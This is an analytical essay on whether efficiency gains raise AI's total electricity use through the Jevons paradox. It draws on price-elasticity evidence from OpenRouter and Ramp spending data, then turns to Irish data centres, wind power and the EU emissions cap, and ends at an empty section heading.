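These figures come from standard tests of openly available models, and a commercial service would probably be more efficient. They also leave out cooling and the rest of the data centre, so Ritchie doubles them. On that basis, asking a chatbot a hundred questions a day uses about 30 watt-hours, while giving an agent 24 jobs a day uses 2,400, or 80 times as much. If one in a hundred of the 10 billion searches became an agent task of this kind, those tasks would use as much electricity as replacing all 10 billion searches with simple queries at 1 watt-hour each.

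"Energy per task" can mean two things. One is the energy needed for the same task, which has been falling at least tenfold a year. The other, used in the identity, is the average over all the tasks people run, which can rise at the same time if people move from questions to videos and agents.

The IEA reports that major AI providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier. If each user had run the same number and mix of tasks, and each task had used a tenth of the energy, electricity use would have fallen by 70 per cent (3 × 0.1 = 0.3). Consumption at AI-focused sites instead rose by 50 per cent, to about five times the level this rough calculation predicts. More tasks per user, heavier tasks and work that doesn't answer any user's request, such as training new models, must together account for the difference. The providers' revenue rose fivefold, so the average user was also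 paying about two-thirds more.

### What the rest of the electricity is for

Text queries can account for only a small part of AI's electricity use. Ritchie compares the 3.65 terawatt-hours from the search calculation with the 155 terawatt-hours that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, and asks what used the other 98 per cent.

Training Grok 4, one of the largest AI models, reportedly used only 0.31 terawatt-hours. Such figures may leave out a lot of the work, because researchers train many experimental versions before the final one. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2022 breakdown from Facebook in which experiments used 10 per cent of the power for AI, training 20 per cent and inference 70 per cent. If the same split applied across the industry in 2025, inference would have used more than 100 terawatt-hours that year. Spencer and colleagues agree that inference now uses more electricity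 than training.

Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people use without asking for it, such as summaries above search results, the ranking of social media posts, advertising, translation and content moderation. Business software, scientific models, images and video add to this. The companies that have published figures for a single query have not published a breakdown by type of use, so nobody outside them can check.

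Google's own figures also suggest that ordinary chatbot questions do not explain the growth in data-centre electricity use. Its median prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, it would take about 135 billion prompts a day to account for the 11.8 terawatt-hours by which its data-centre consumption grew in 2025. That is more than ten times the number of internet searches made worldwide each day. A small number of very long prompts could raise the average well above the median, but the average would have to be many times the median for ordinary questions to explain the growth.

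The 33-fold gain is for text prompts, but most of the growth seems to come from something else. A fall in the cost of one service can't cause direct rebound in another, although the same improvements in chips and software may have made both cheaper.

### Whether efficiency caused the growth

Efficiency and electricity use have both risen since 2018, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. During the earlier plateau, from 2010 to 2018, energy use per compute instance fell by 84 per cent. If the number of instances had stayed the same, data centres would have needed about 32 terawatt-hours in 2018, down from 194 in 2010. They used 205. The rebound could therefore be anywhere from zero, if cheaper computing caused none of the extra use, to about 107 per cent, which is backfire, if it caused all of it.

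If smartphones and streaming video would have raised demand to 6.5 times as many instances anyway, the rebound was zero. In that case, data centres would have used about 1,260 terawatt-hours in 2018 with the technology of 2010, and efficiency saved more than 1,000 terawatt-hours. Both calculations use the same electricity figures, and the true rebound was probably somewhere between their results. The plateau in electricity use therefore doesn't refute the Jevons paradox.

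For the years since, the case for a large rebound rests on uses that would not exist at the old cost. Spencer and colleagues name the Jevons paradox as one reason to expect AI's total consumption to rise. If energy per task has fallen tenfold a year, an agent task that now takes 100 watt-hours would have taken 10 kilowatt-hours two years earlier. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost a dollar instead of a cent, not counting the chips. Few people would have run 24 such tasks a day at that price. Early steam engines were similarly too expensive to run for many later uses.

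Agents are also not limited by human attention, because they can keep working while their users do something else. As long as AI chips are scarce, more efficient software may not save any electricity. If a company can sell all the computing its chips can do, halving the chip time a program needs frees capacity that the company immediately fills. The chips draw about as much power as before, and the rebound is close to 100 per cent until demand runs out.

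There are also good reasons to think that most of the growth would have happened without efficiency gains. A coding agent of 2026 can do work that no model could do in 2022 at any price, so people may be buying it more for the new ability than for the lower price. Companies also build much of their capacity in anticipation of future use. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend 75 per cent more in 2026, while investors worried that revenue would not keep up. Companies that fear falling behind a rival will train larger models whether or not computing has become cheaper. Competition also encourages them to answer easy questions with larger models than necessary, which raises energy use independently of price.

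Electricity is too small a share of the cost of AI computing to have driven the boom. Spencer and colleagues put the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computers. Spread over five years, the midpoint is $9,000 a year. Running one kilowatt constantly for a year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $880 at ten cents each. Electricity is therefore roughly 9 per cent of the total, before staff and interest, so a chip that saves only electricity should produce little direct rebound. But most of the recent fall in energy per task seems to come from software that also reduces the number of chips needed, so a large rebound remains possible.

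Companies tend to assume that they would have done as much computing without efficiency gains. Brandt writes that Google's carbon footprint in 2025 would have been five times larger without more efficient hardware and software and purchases of clean energy. The efficiency part of that saving is fully accurate only if Google would have done the same amount of computing on less efficient machines. That would have required far more chips and power when both were scarce, so the true saving is probably smaller.

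Some rebound is very likely on this evidence, because many of the heaviest uses depend on computing having become cheap. It is unknown whether the rebound exceeds 100 per cent, and the growth in total consumption is not enough to determine this. Better data could narrow the range, and the most basic need is for companies to report electricity use and the number of tasks separately for training, text, images, video, agents and background features. Anyone could then calculate how much of the growth came from more users, more tasks per user and more electricity per task.

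Such a breakdown would not show why people changed what they do. To learn that, researchers need cases in which only one cause changed. If a company cuts a model's price without altering the model, any extra use compared with similar models whose price stayed the same is a response to the lower price. If it releases a more capable model at the old price, the extra use is a response to the model's greater ability. Records of how busy new data centres are would help to identify investment that ran ahead of demand. A company that builds for customers it doesn't yet have will have idle chips, while one responding to cheaper computing should be able to keep its chips busy.

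## Price cuts on AI models and the extra use they caused

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at a small fraction of the price. Many investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than expected, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that this was the Jevons paradox again and that people would use far more AI as it became cheaper. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) describes this argument in *There's not enough AI* as the AI industry's pitch so far.

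A price cut on an existing model offers a fairly direct test of the rebound effect. As in the earlier example where all costs fell together, total resource use rises if the price elasticity is above 1. Equivalently, it rises if customers spend more in total after the cut.

This works only if the elasticity is that of the whole market, because a customer who moves from one AI company to another adds nothing to total use. The price must also have fallen because tokens take fewer resources to produce. If a company instead cuts its price by accepting a smaller profit, every additional token adds to resource use, whatever the elasticity.

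### Price differences between sellers of the same model

The most careful estimate so far comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of AI models. Simply comparing prices with use would be misleading, since the best models tend to be both expensive and popular. The economists therefore compared prices for the same model. Anyone can download and run an open model, so more than 20 companies may sell access to an identical one at different prices. In simplified form, their regression is:

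log(tokens) = −e × log(price) + speed, delay and prompt limit + model-and-day effect + provider-and-model effect

Here e is the price elasticity. The model-and-day effect removes whatever affects a model on a given day, such as publicity or a new competitor. The provider-and-model effect removes lasting differences between sellers, such as a better reputation. The elasticity therefore measures how a seller's use changes when its price moves relative to other sellers of the same model on the same day.

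The estimated elasticity is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. It is based on 32,539 observations, each for one seller, model and day. Without the adjustments for model and seller, the estimate would have been 0.55.

An elasticity of 1.11 is just above the dividing line of 1, but it applies to a price cut by a single seller. If one seller cuts its price by 10 per cent, its use rises by about 12 per cent, partly because customers switch from other sellers of the same model. If every seller makes the same cut at once, customers have no reason to switch, and only the new use is left. If half of the single seller's gain came from competitors, for instance, the market-wide elasticity would be about 0.55. OpenRouter's software adds to the switching because it often chooses the seller for the customer, partly by price. Demirer and colleagues conclude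 that the market-wide elasticity is substantially below 1.11 and that their results go against a Jevons paradox in the short run.

However, they did not measure the market-wide figure. If all sellers of a model had cut prices together and use had doubled, the model-and-day effect would have absorbed the whole increase. The conclusion depends on the reasonable assumption that switching between two sellers of an identical product is easier than finding new work for AI. It also applies to a particular group, OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly start-ups and app developers. Programming accounts for nearly half of OpenRouter's recent use.

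Demirer and colleagues leave open how price cuts affect AI use in the long run, because firms take time to decide whether to use AI and for what. A company may build a customer-service system around a cheap model a year after the price fell, and a regression on daily price changes will not capture that use.

Their other findings show how hard it would be to estimate a long-run elasticity. The price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. The number of tokens they bought grew enormously. To estimate an elasticity for "AI" in that year, one would have to separate the response to lower prices from the response to new abilities, and the totals don't allow that.

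When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of the previous version fell. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, which was cheap and fast but not among the most capable models, seemed to add to total use without taking much from competitors. This is the best sign in the paper that cheap models create new demand, although the comparison covers only about 20 days on either side of each release and has no control group. Low prices alone don't win over most customers. Open models cost 87 per cent less than closed ones of the same measured ability, but processed only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025.

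### OpenRouter's discount in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the most powerful; Terra, a mid-range model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenRouter's customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its own list prices, by 20 per cent for Terra and roughly 80 per cent for Luna, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports. With both reductions, OpenRouter's customers paid 60 per cent less for Terra and about 90 per cent less for Luna than before.

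OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discount with the preceding 19 days. An implied elasticity follows from these figures:

elasticity = log(new use / old use) / log(old price / new price)

For Terra this is log 5.6 / log 2.5, or about 1.9. For Luna it is log 13.8 / log 10, or about 1.1.

| Model | Price cut | Daily tokens | Implied elasticity | Implied spending |
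|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 1.9 | 2.2 times |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.1 | 1.4 times |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | – | 1.1 times |

The full cuts applied only from 30 July, so these elasticities are slightly too low for the discount as a whole. Both are above 1, and customers spent more on each model after the cuts, which looks like a Jevons paradox.

The price cuts very probably caused much of the increase in use of these two models. Sol came out on the same day without a discount, and its use grew by only 11 per cent. When Sol got its own 50 per cent discount on 17 August, its use jumped immediately. But this shows only that developers respond to the price of a particular model.

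Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. About three-quarters of that 7.1-percentage-point gain came from other companies (5.3 points) and the rest from other OpenAI models (1.9 points; figures are rounded). After the list-price cut, for example, the programmer Willison (2026) moved a demonstration website from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna, which gave OpenAI a customer but did not change the work the website did.

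A company can gain market share whether or not the market grows. OpenRouter also reports that OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1 to 12.4 per cent, which implies that total use of the platform grew by no more than about 15 per cent. Since Sol grew by 11 per cent without a discount, much of the platform's growth would probably have happened without the price cuts. Rivals' use also rose slightly, even though their share fell. Some of the extra use of Terra and Luna may have been new, but far less than the multiples of 5.6 and 13.8 suggest.

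Timing also inflates the multiples. The models launched on 9 July, so the comparison period is almost entirely their first 18 days, when few developers had built anything with them. Sol was just as new, so it is a useful control, but developers may try a company's most powerful model immediately and adopt its cheaper ones more slowly.

The change in use after the discount is even harder to explain by price. Daily use of Terra and Luna was 38 per cent higher in the six days after the discount than during it, although their prices had about doubled. With the elasticities in the table, use should have fallen by more than half. In a separate post, OpenRouter attributed the increase mostly to "a few whales", or very large customers. Only 32 per cent of the customers who used the models during the discount continued to use them afterwards.

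OpenAI's list-price cuts remained in force, so Luna still cost 80 per cent less than at its launch, and the lasting increase doesn't show that customers would have paid the original price. A brief discount might also have a lasting effect if it leads customers to set up systems that they then keep running. Six days of data are too few to tell whether that happened or whether a few large customers were going to arrive anyway.

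OpenRouter also has a commercial interest in customers spending more because, according to Demirer and colleagues, it charges them 5.5 per cent when they buy credits. For OpenAI, a discount that wins customers from Google or Anthropic can be worthwhile even if total AI use does not rise.

### Business spending in late 2026

Data on what companies pay for AI come closer to a market-wide test because they cover several sellers. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, publishes an index based on payments by more than 85,000 American businesses (Ramp, 2026). Its token figures come from a smaller group that uses Ramp's software to track AI bills, and Ramp warns that this group is not representative.

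Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price of a million tokens fell 41 per cent, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. It also reports the first sign of a stall in spending. Among the top 1 per cent of AI spenders, the median firm cut its monthly spending per employee from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August. This top 1 per cent accounts for 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, warned that growth in volume might not make up for falling prices. In early November, SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) still described July as the peak for the heaviest spenders.

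The drop in August may have been partly due to incomplete data. Ramp revises its figures as more transactions come in, and it later put August at $8,568, above its earlier figure for July. Unless July's figure rose by a similar amount, the drop disappears. Many engineers also take holidays in August. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that total AI spending reached a new peak in October and that the figure for the top 1 per cent rose to $10,200. "Stall" still fairly describes the growth rate, because total spending rose by only 1.65 per cent that month.

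Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, the number of tokens rose by 37.1 per cent but spending on them rose by only 8.9 per cent, so the average price per token must have fallen by about 21 per cent. If all of the extra use was a response to price, the elasticity would be about 1.4. Individual weeks vary a lot, however. Over the whole of October, token spending rose by only 2.1 per cent at OpenAI and 0.5 per cent at Anthropic. With the same fall in price, that would imply about 28 per cent more tokens and an elasticity of slightly more than 1.

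Even this estimate probably overstates the immediate response to price. The share of businesses paying for AI was still growing, by a percentage point in October, and existing customers were finding new uses. Some of the 28 per cent would have occurred even if prices had not changed, so the response to price alone was probably below 1. That agrees with Demirer and colleagues, although the method used here is much cruder.

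A comparison of the two main sellers also suggests that price was not the only influence on use. In the four weeks to 23 October, Ramp's measure of the average price fell by 42 per cent at OpenAI and 16 per cent at Anthropic. Yet Ramp's market-share figures imply that use of OpenAI's models grew by about 27 per cent and use of Anthropic's by about 46 per cent. The exact numbers deserve little weight because they swing from week to week, but if use depended simply on price, use of OpenAI's models should have grown faster.

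Anthropic's securities filing also shows slower growth, but revenue still grew quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about 47 per cent more than in the second quarter. Growth in the second quarter was 144 per cent. In dollars, Anthropic added about $5.4 billion in the third quarter and $6.8 billion in the second. Ramp's data miss much of this revenue because many large customers sign contracts directly with Anthropic or buy its models through cloud companies.

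According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), new model prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is only about 3 per cent of what Anthropic would otherwise have earned from the same use. Revenue still rose by billions, which is compatible with a strong response to lower prices. But Anthropic also released new models and gained customers in those months, and the filing's totals don't separate these causes.

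### How far demand can grow

The case for a long-run Jevons paradox depends on businesses continuing to find uses for cheaper AI. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) finds that a typical firm's AI spending grows by 23.6 per cent a month in its first year and by 6.8 per cent a month after eighteen months. Kharazian takes this slowdown as evidence against limitless demand. Still, growth of 6.8 per cent a month more than doubles spending in a year, and token use grows faster than spending if token prices are falling. The figures do not show at what level demand will stop growing.

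Kharazian also checked whether AI agents had begun to work around the clock, which would spread AI use more evenly over the week than other business activity. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card payments. Employees apparently still started and supervised most of the work, so human attention limited demand in these businesses in the autumn of 2026.

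Some investors see much stronger evidence of a Jevons paradox. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, calculates from Ramp's data that a 1 per cent fall in price leads to 4.3 per cent more tokens. The calculation uses logarithms to compare an 11.1-fold increase in tokens with a 43 per cent fall in price. But spending rose to only 4.7 times its earlier level, according to the same post. If so, the average price per token fell by 58 per cent (to 4.7/11.1 of its old value), and the same calculation gives only about 2.8 per cent more tokens for each 1 per cent fall in price.

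Even 2.8 is not a price elasticity, because it is calculated as if price caused all the growth in AI use. Better models, new customers and growing familiarity with AI also increased use in 2026. On OpenRouter in 2025, the average price hardly changed while use rose sharply, so the same calculation would have produced an almost infinite elasticity. Tunguz acknowledges that average prices mix real price cuts with moves to cheaper models.

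### From tokens to electricity

A 37 per cent rise in tokens could raise electricity use by more or less than 37 per cent, because the energy needed for each token varies widely. Demirer and colleagues describe how the computation differs between types of token. A model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer one token at a time, which takes more computation. Tokens that it produces while reasoning need the most computation. Cached tokens, which are parts of a prompt that the system has already processed and stored, need very little.

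Agents reuse long prompts many times, so they can use huge numbers of cached tokens. Companies have encouraged this. In September 2026, Anthropic cut the price of reading cached tokens by 75 per cent and left its basic prices unchanged, according to Forkast (2026). If customers respond by using more cached tokens, total tokens can rise steeply and the average price can fall, with little effect on electricity use.

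Switching to a smaller model also saves electricity. By the estimates given earlier, a medium-sized model uses 84 per cent less electricity for a text answer than a large one, so a customer who switches would have to ask for about six times as many answers to use up the saving. In September Ramp reported that cheaper, standard models were driving the growth in volume and that some businesses had made them the default for their staff. Some of the growth in tokens therefore probably replaced use of larger models.

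The reason for a price cut can matter just as much. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* presents the cuts to Luna and Terra as efficiency gains passed on to customers. The only figure Willison quotes from OpenAI is a 20 per cent reduction in the cost of running its models, from improvements to the software that carries out their calculations, but Luna's price fell by 80 per cent. OpenAI may have made other savings, but a thinner profit margin could explain much of the difference.

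Suppose Luna's market-wide elasticity is exactly 1, so that an 80 per cent price cut leads to five times as many tokens. If the energy per token also falls by 80 per cent, electricity use stays the same. If it falls by only 20 per cent, electricity use quadruples. An elasticity of 1 therefore separates rising from falling electricity use only when energy per token falls by the same percentage as the price.

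The same reasoning gives a rough range for how much more computing the businesses in Ramp's token data used between late September and late October. If prices fell entirely because tokens cost less to supply, including through the move to cached tokens and smaller models, computing rose about as much as spending, by 9 per cent. If prices fell entirely because sellers took lower profit margins, with the same mix of tokens and models, computing rose by 37 per cent. Electricity use probably grew by something in between, although rising rents for AI chips could make even the lower figure too high, because the same money then buys less computing. Neither figure includes the electricity used to train new models.

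## Ireland: wind power, data centres and the European emissions cap

Data centres used 23 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, and wind power made up about a third of the country's generation. Both have grown quickly on a small grid, so critics often use Ireland as an example of clean power being absorbed by new uses. But Irish power stations are part of the European Union's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions from power generation and heavy industry, so extra emissions in Ireland may force cuts elsewhere.

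### Growth in data centres and wind power

Daly (2024), in *Data centres in the context of Ireland’s carbon budgets*, compares the growth of the two in a study that the campaign group Friends of the Earth Ireland commissioned. Data-centre demand grew by 22.6 per cent a year from 2015 to 2023, while demand from everyone else grew by 0.4 per cent. Newer figures from the CSO, Ireland's Central Statistics Office, extend the record to 2025:

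| Year | Data centres (TWh) | All other customers (TWh) | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 23.4 | 5% |
| 2017 | 1.8 | 24.0 | 7% |
| 2020 | 3.0 | 24.0 | 11% |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 24.2 | 21% |
| 2025 | 7.7 | 25.3 | 23% |

Between 2017 and 2023, data centres' annual electricity consumption rose by 4.6 terawatt-hours, somewhat more than the rise in annual wind generation. Daly concludes that data centres absorbed all the additional wind power, which is why fossil generation did not fall.

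Wind power and data centres grew at different times, however. Daly's estimates imply that wind farms built between 2020 and 2023 added only about 1 terawatt-hour a year, so most of the growth in wind power probably came before 2020. Data centres' electricity use grew by 1.3 terawatt-hours from 2017 to 2020 and by 3.3 in the next three years. Emissions from electricity generation fell every year from 2016 to 2020 and were higher again in 2021 and 2022, according to the Irish Environmental Protection Agency's *Ireland's Provisional Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2026). The agency attributes the increase to less renewable power and a return to dirtier fuels.

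Data centres' electricity use has grown more slowly since 2023, by about 10 per cent a year, and other customers have begun to use more too. Data centres accounted for 85 per cent of the growth in consumption from 2015 to 2023 but only 55 per cent from 2023 to 2025. In its *Annual Review 2026*, the Climate Change Advisory Council, which advises the Irish government, still attributes the growth in demand "almost entirely" to data centres, but this fits the earlier period better than the last two years.

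Some of the apparent slowdown may come from how consumption is measured. CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025* uses readings from meters on the mains network, according to its background notes, so it omits electricity that data centres generate for themselves from gas. By November 2024, 11 data centres had contracts to connect to the gas network, though fewer than five were using gas. Daly cites a projection by the gas network's operator that gas demand from these 11 sites will rise from 0.2 terawatt-hours in 2023/24 to 2.7 in 2030/31.

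### What would have happened without the data centres

Nobody can trace power from a particular wind farm to a particular customer on a shared grid, so the claim that data centres absorbed the wind power rests on comparing two totals that happen to be about the same size. To find out what difference either the data centres or the wind power made, one has to imagine Ireland without it.

Without the new wind farms, Ireland would have had to burn more fuel or import more power to supply the same data centres. The wind farms therefore displaced fossil fuels nearly one for one, although a regression like York's would probably have shown hardly any displacement.

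If data centres had not grown but Ireland had built the same wind farms, fossil generation in 2023 could have been up to 4.6 terawatt-hours lower. Assuming, as Daly does, that a gas plant emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, emissions would have been 1.8 million tonnes lower, about a quarter of the electricity sector's total that year. This comparison matters more to Daly's argument because it shows the emissions cut Ireland gave up by adding so much demand.

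However, some wind farms might not exist without data centres to buy their power. The more of them there are, the less fossil fuel Ireland would have saved by doing without the data centres' growth:

| Annual wind generation that depended on data centres | Fossil generation avoided in 2023 without their growth | Emissions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 TWh | 1.8 million tonnes |
| 0.5 TWh | 4.1 TWh | 1.6 million tonnes |
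| 2.3 TWh | 2.3 TWh | 0.9 million tonnes |

The middle row is based on Daly's estimate of the new wind power that companies financed. The wind industry estimates that power purchase agreements with companies financed half of the wind capacity built between 2020 and 2023. Daly estimates that this half generated just over 0.5 terawatt-hours a year, equivalent to 16 per cent of the growth in data-centre demand over the same period.

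The 16 per cent could overstate or understate the data centres' contribution. It includes contracts signed by other kinds of company, and nobody has published the data centres' share. Counting all of it also assumes that the wind farms would not have gone ahead without the contracts, which is hard to establish in any such case. But the figure leaves out solar power and projects still under construction. Meta, for example, agreed in 2023 to buy the output of two of Ireland's largest solar farms.

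The data-centre industry replies that its demand pays for wind farms. Banks will lend a developer the money to build only if it has a guaranteed long-term buyer for the power. Daly acknowledges that government auctions cannot give every developer such a guarantee and that future demand is uncertain, so a contract with a data centre can be valuable. Cloud Infrastructure Ireland, an industry group, argues that offshore wind in particular needs large new customers. This argument may become stronger in the 2030s, because Ireland plans to build far more offshore wind than its present customers could use. Daly agrees that the country may one day have a surplus, but would rather use it to make aviation fuel or fertiliser, or to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

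There is good evidence that a shortage of customers was not the main obstacle to building wind farms in the years up to 2025. The council reports that onshore wind capacity has grown by only about 0.16 gigawatts a year since 2020, less than half the rate needed to meet the government's 2025 target. At the end of 2025, 36 onshore projects with a combined capacity of 2.1 gigawatts were waiting for a planning decision. When planning permission is the main constraint, a data centre's contract may only determine who buys the output of a wind farm that would have been built anyway. The true figure for 2023 is therefore probably closer to the top two rows of the table than to the bottom one.

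Even so, the savings in the table are upper limits, because Ireland cannot use all the wind power it could generate. The grid operator limits wind, solar and power from undersea cables to 75 per cent of the supply at any moment, and some lines cannot carry all the power that windy areas produce. About 10 per cent of potential renewable output was wasted in 2025. Data centres run day and night, so on windy nights they use some wind power that would otherwise be wasted. Without them, Ireland would have burned less gas, but it would also have imported less electricity and wasted more wind power.

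### Why cheap power was not the main attraction

Electricity in Ireland is too expensive for cheap wind power to have drawn the data centres there. If it had, the wind farms would have displaced little fossil fuel. The wholesale price averaged €114 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the second highest in Western Europe and 30 per cent above the EU average of €88. Gas is expensive, and gas plants often set the price for the whole market. Wind lowers the price, but not enough to make Ireland a cheap place to run computers. In March 2026 the price averaged €94 on the windiest days and €179 when there was little wind.

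The timing of the growth also does not fit the idea that cheap power drove it. Wholesale prices rose sixfold between 2020 and 2022, from €37 to €225, yet data-centre consumption grew by 32 per cent in 2021 and 31 per cent in 2022, faster than in any other year since 2015. Growth then slowed to 10 per cent a year as prices came down. These figures do not prove that price is irrelevant, because companies had planned many of the data centres years earlier and some had probably fixed their power prices in advance.

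Companies had other reasons to choose Ireland. Google, Meta and Microsoft run much of their European business from Dublin, where they benefit from low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce inside the EU. Together with Amazon, they account for about two-thirds of the €15 billion invested in Irish data centres. The mild climate also reduces the need for cooling. If electricity is about 9 per cent of the cost of an AI data centre, as estimated earlier, paying 30 per cent more for it raises the total cost by less than 3 per cent, which a difference in tax could easily outweigh.

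The growth of Irish data centres is therefore mostly not a rebound effect, although it used as much electricity as the new wind farms produced. Demand would have grown without the wind farms, at least somewhere. If Ireland had turned the data centres away, companies would probably have built many of them in other countries, and the effect on the world's emissions would have depended on which countries they chose. In 2024 Irish power stations emitted an average of 226 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with 22 in France. The average is much higher in some European countries that still burn a lot of coal.

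### Why electricity emissions fell in 2025

Greenhouse gas emissions from electricity fell from 6.89 million tonnes in 2024 to 6.30 million in 2025, a drop of 8.5 per cent. The council's earlier estimate of 8.9 per cent covers only carbon dioxide from power stations. Emissions fell even though data centres used more power, which might suggest that clean electricity had finally grown faster than demand.

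Based on the agency's percentages, Irish renewable generation rose by about 0.8 terawatt-hours in 2025. That was slightly more than the 0.7 terawatt-hour rise in data-centre consumption, but less than the rise in total demand, which was about 1.3 terawatt-hours. Net imports rose by 1.1 terawatt-hours, partly through a new cable to Britain. Without the extra imports, Irish fossil generation would have had to rise.

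The other main cause was the end of coal burning in June 2025 at Moneypoint, Ireland's only coal-fired power station. Even in its last half-year, coal produced 7 per cent of the sector's carbon dioxide while supplying only 1.3 per cent of its electricity, so replacing it with gas brings a large but one-off cut in emissions.

Imports lower Ireland's reported emissions because countries count emissions where power stations burn the fuel, so imported electricity counts as zero in Ireland. The agency estimates that generating the 6.1 terawatt-hours imported in 2025 at home would have added more than 1.3 million tonnes of emissions. That is about 210 grams per kilowatt-hour, close to the average for all Irish electricity, including wind. But wind farms cannot raise their output on demand to replace imports. If gas plants had supplied all of the missing power at Daly's rate of 400 grams, the extra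 emissions would have been about 2.5 million tonnes, and Irish electricity emissions would have fallen by about 14 per cent since 2018 instead of the 38 per cent that Ireland reports.

Growth in data centres' electricity use also limited the decline in 2025. If their consumption had stayed at its 2024 level and Ireland had burned less gas as a result, emissions would have fallen by about 12 or 13 per cent. The decline slowed in early 2026. The EPA's *Quarterly Greenhouse Gas Emissions Indicator Report 2026 Quarter 1* puts electricity emissions about 33,000 tonnes lower than a year earlier, a drop of roughly 2 per cent of a typical quarter's total.

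### How the European emissions cap works

Every power station and large factory in the European system must hand in one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. The EU auctions some permits and gives others away, and it reduces the number it issues each year. Companies can trade permits or save them. The system covers fuel-burning plants with a heat input above 20 megawatts, so it also applies to the gas generators at many large data centres.

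Suppose new data centres cause Irish gas plants to emit an extra million tonnes, and the number of permits is fixed:

1. The owners of the gas plants buy a million more permits.
2. No additional permits are available, so the price rises until other companies are willing to do without a million of theirs.
3. Those companies cut their own emissions because that has become cheaper than buying permits. A coal plant in Poland might run for fewer hours, or a German cement works might switch fuel.

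Total emissions in the system do not change. A million tonnes is a very small part of a market that covers about a billion tonnes a year, so the price would hardly move, but many small cuts elsewhere would add up to the full million. Even if more efficient computers led to backfire in electricity use, the rebound in European emissions would be zero. Other electricity users and industrial firms would bear the cost through slightly higher prices.

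The same reasoning applies to wind farms. If a new Irish wind farm cuts gas generation and saves a million tonnes of carbon dioxide, the gas plants need a million fewer permits. The permit price falls slightly, and companies elsewhere emit the million tonnes instead. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. Under a strictly fixed cap, neither data centres nor the wind farms they pay for change Europe's total emissions, which weakens both sides of the Irish debate.

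### The permit reserve and imports from Britain

In practice the number of permits can change. Companies accumulated a large surplus of unused permits in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and since 2019 the EU has moved part of the surplus into a reserve by holding back permits from auctions. Under rules adopted in 2023, it holds back permits equal to 24 per cent of the surplus each year while the surplus exceeds 1,096 million. Permits in the reserve beyond 400 million become invalid.

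Extra emissions can then increase the total. If an Irish gas plant emits one more tonne, it uses a permit that someone would otherwise have saved, so the surplus shrinks by one. The reserve takes in 0.24 fewer permits that year. The surplus is still 0.76 smaller the following year, so the reserve takes in another 0.18 fewer. If the reserve is already above its limit, each permit it doesn't take in is one that the EU doesn't cancel. After n years of this:

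permits saved from cancellation = 1 − 0.76ⁿ

After three years, 0.56 tonnes of each extra tonne emitted in Ireland are a net addition to Europe's emissions, and other companies have to cut only the remaining 0.44 tonnes. By the same arithmetic, a wind farm that saves a tonne in Ireland reduces the European total by 0.56 tonnes.

The result depends heavily on the size of the surplus. If it is between 833 million and 1,096 million permits, the reserve takes in everything above 833 million, so one extra tonne in Ireland can prevent the cancellation of one whole permit. Below 833 million, the reserve takes in nothing, and the cap works as if it were fixed. If companies expect data centres to make permits expensive in the 2030s, they will keep more of them now, which enlarges the surplus and leads to more cancellations. Growth in data centres could then even reduce total emissions. The EU has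 also revised these rules more than once, and a long period of high prices would pressure governments to issue more permits.

Imports from Britain are a further complication because Britain left the European system in 2021 and set up its own. When Ireland buys more British power, Irish plants need fewer European permits, and companies elsewhere in the EU can use the ones left over. British power stations may burn more gas to supply the exports, which requires British permits. If both caps are fully used, total emissions stay the same. But if Britain has spare permits, its emissions can rise without forcing cuts elsewhere in Britain, and the combined total goes up. The cable that Ireland is building to France will not cause this problem because France is in the European system.

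### Ireland's own carbon budgets

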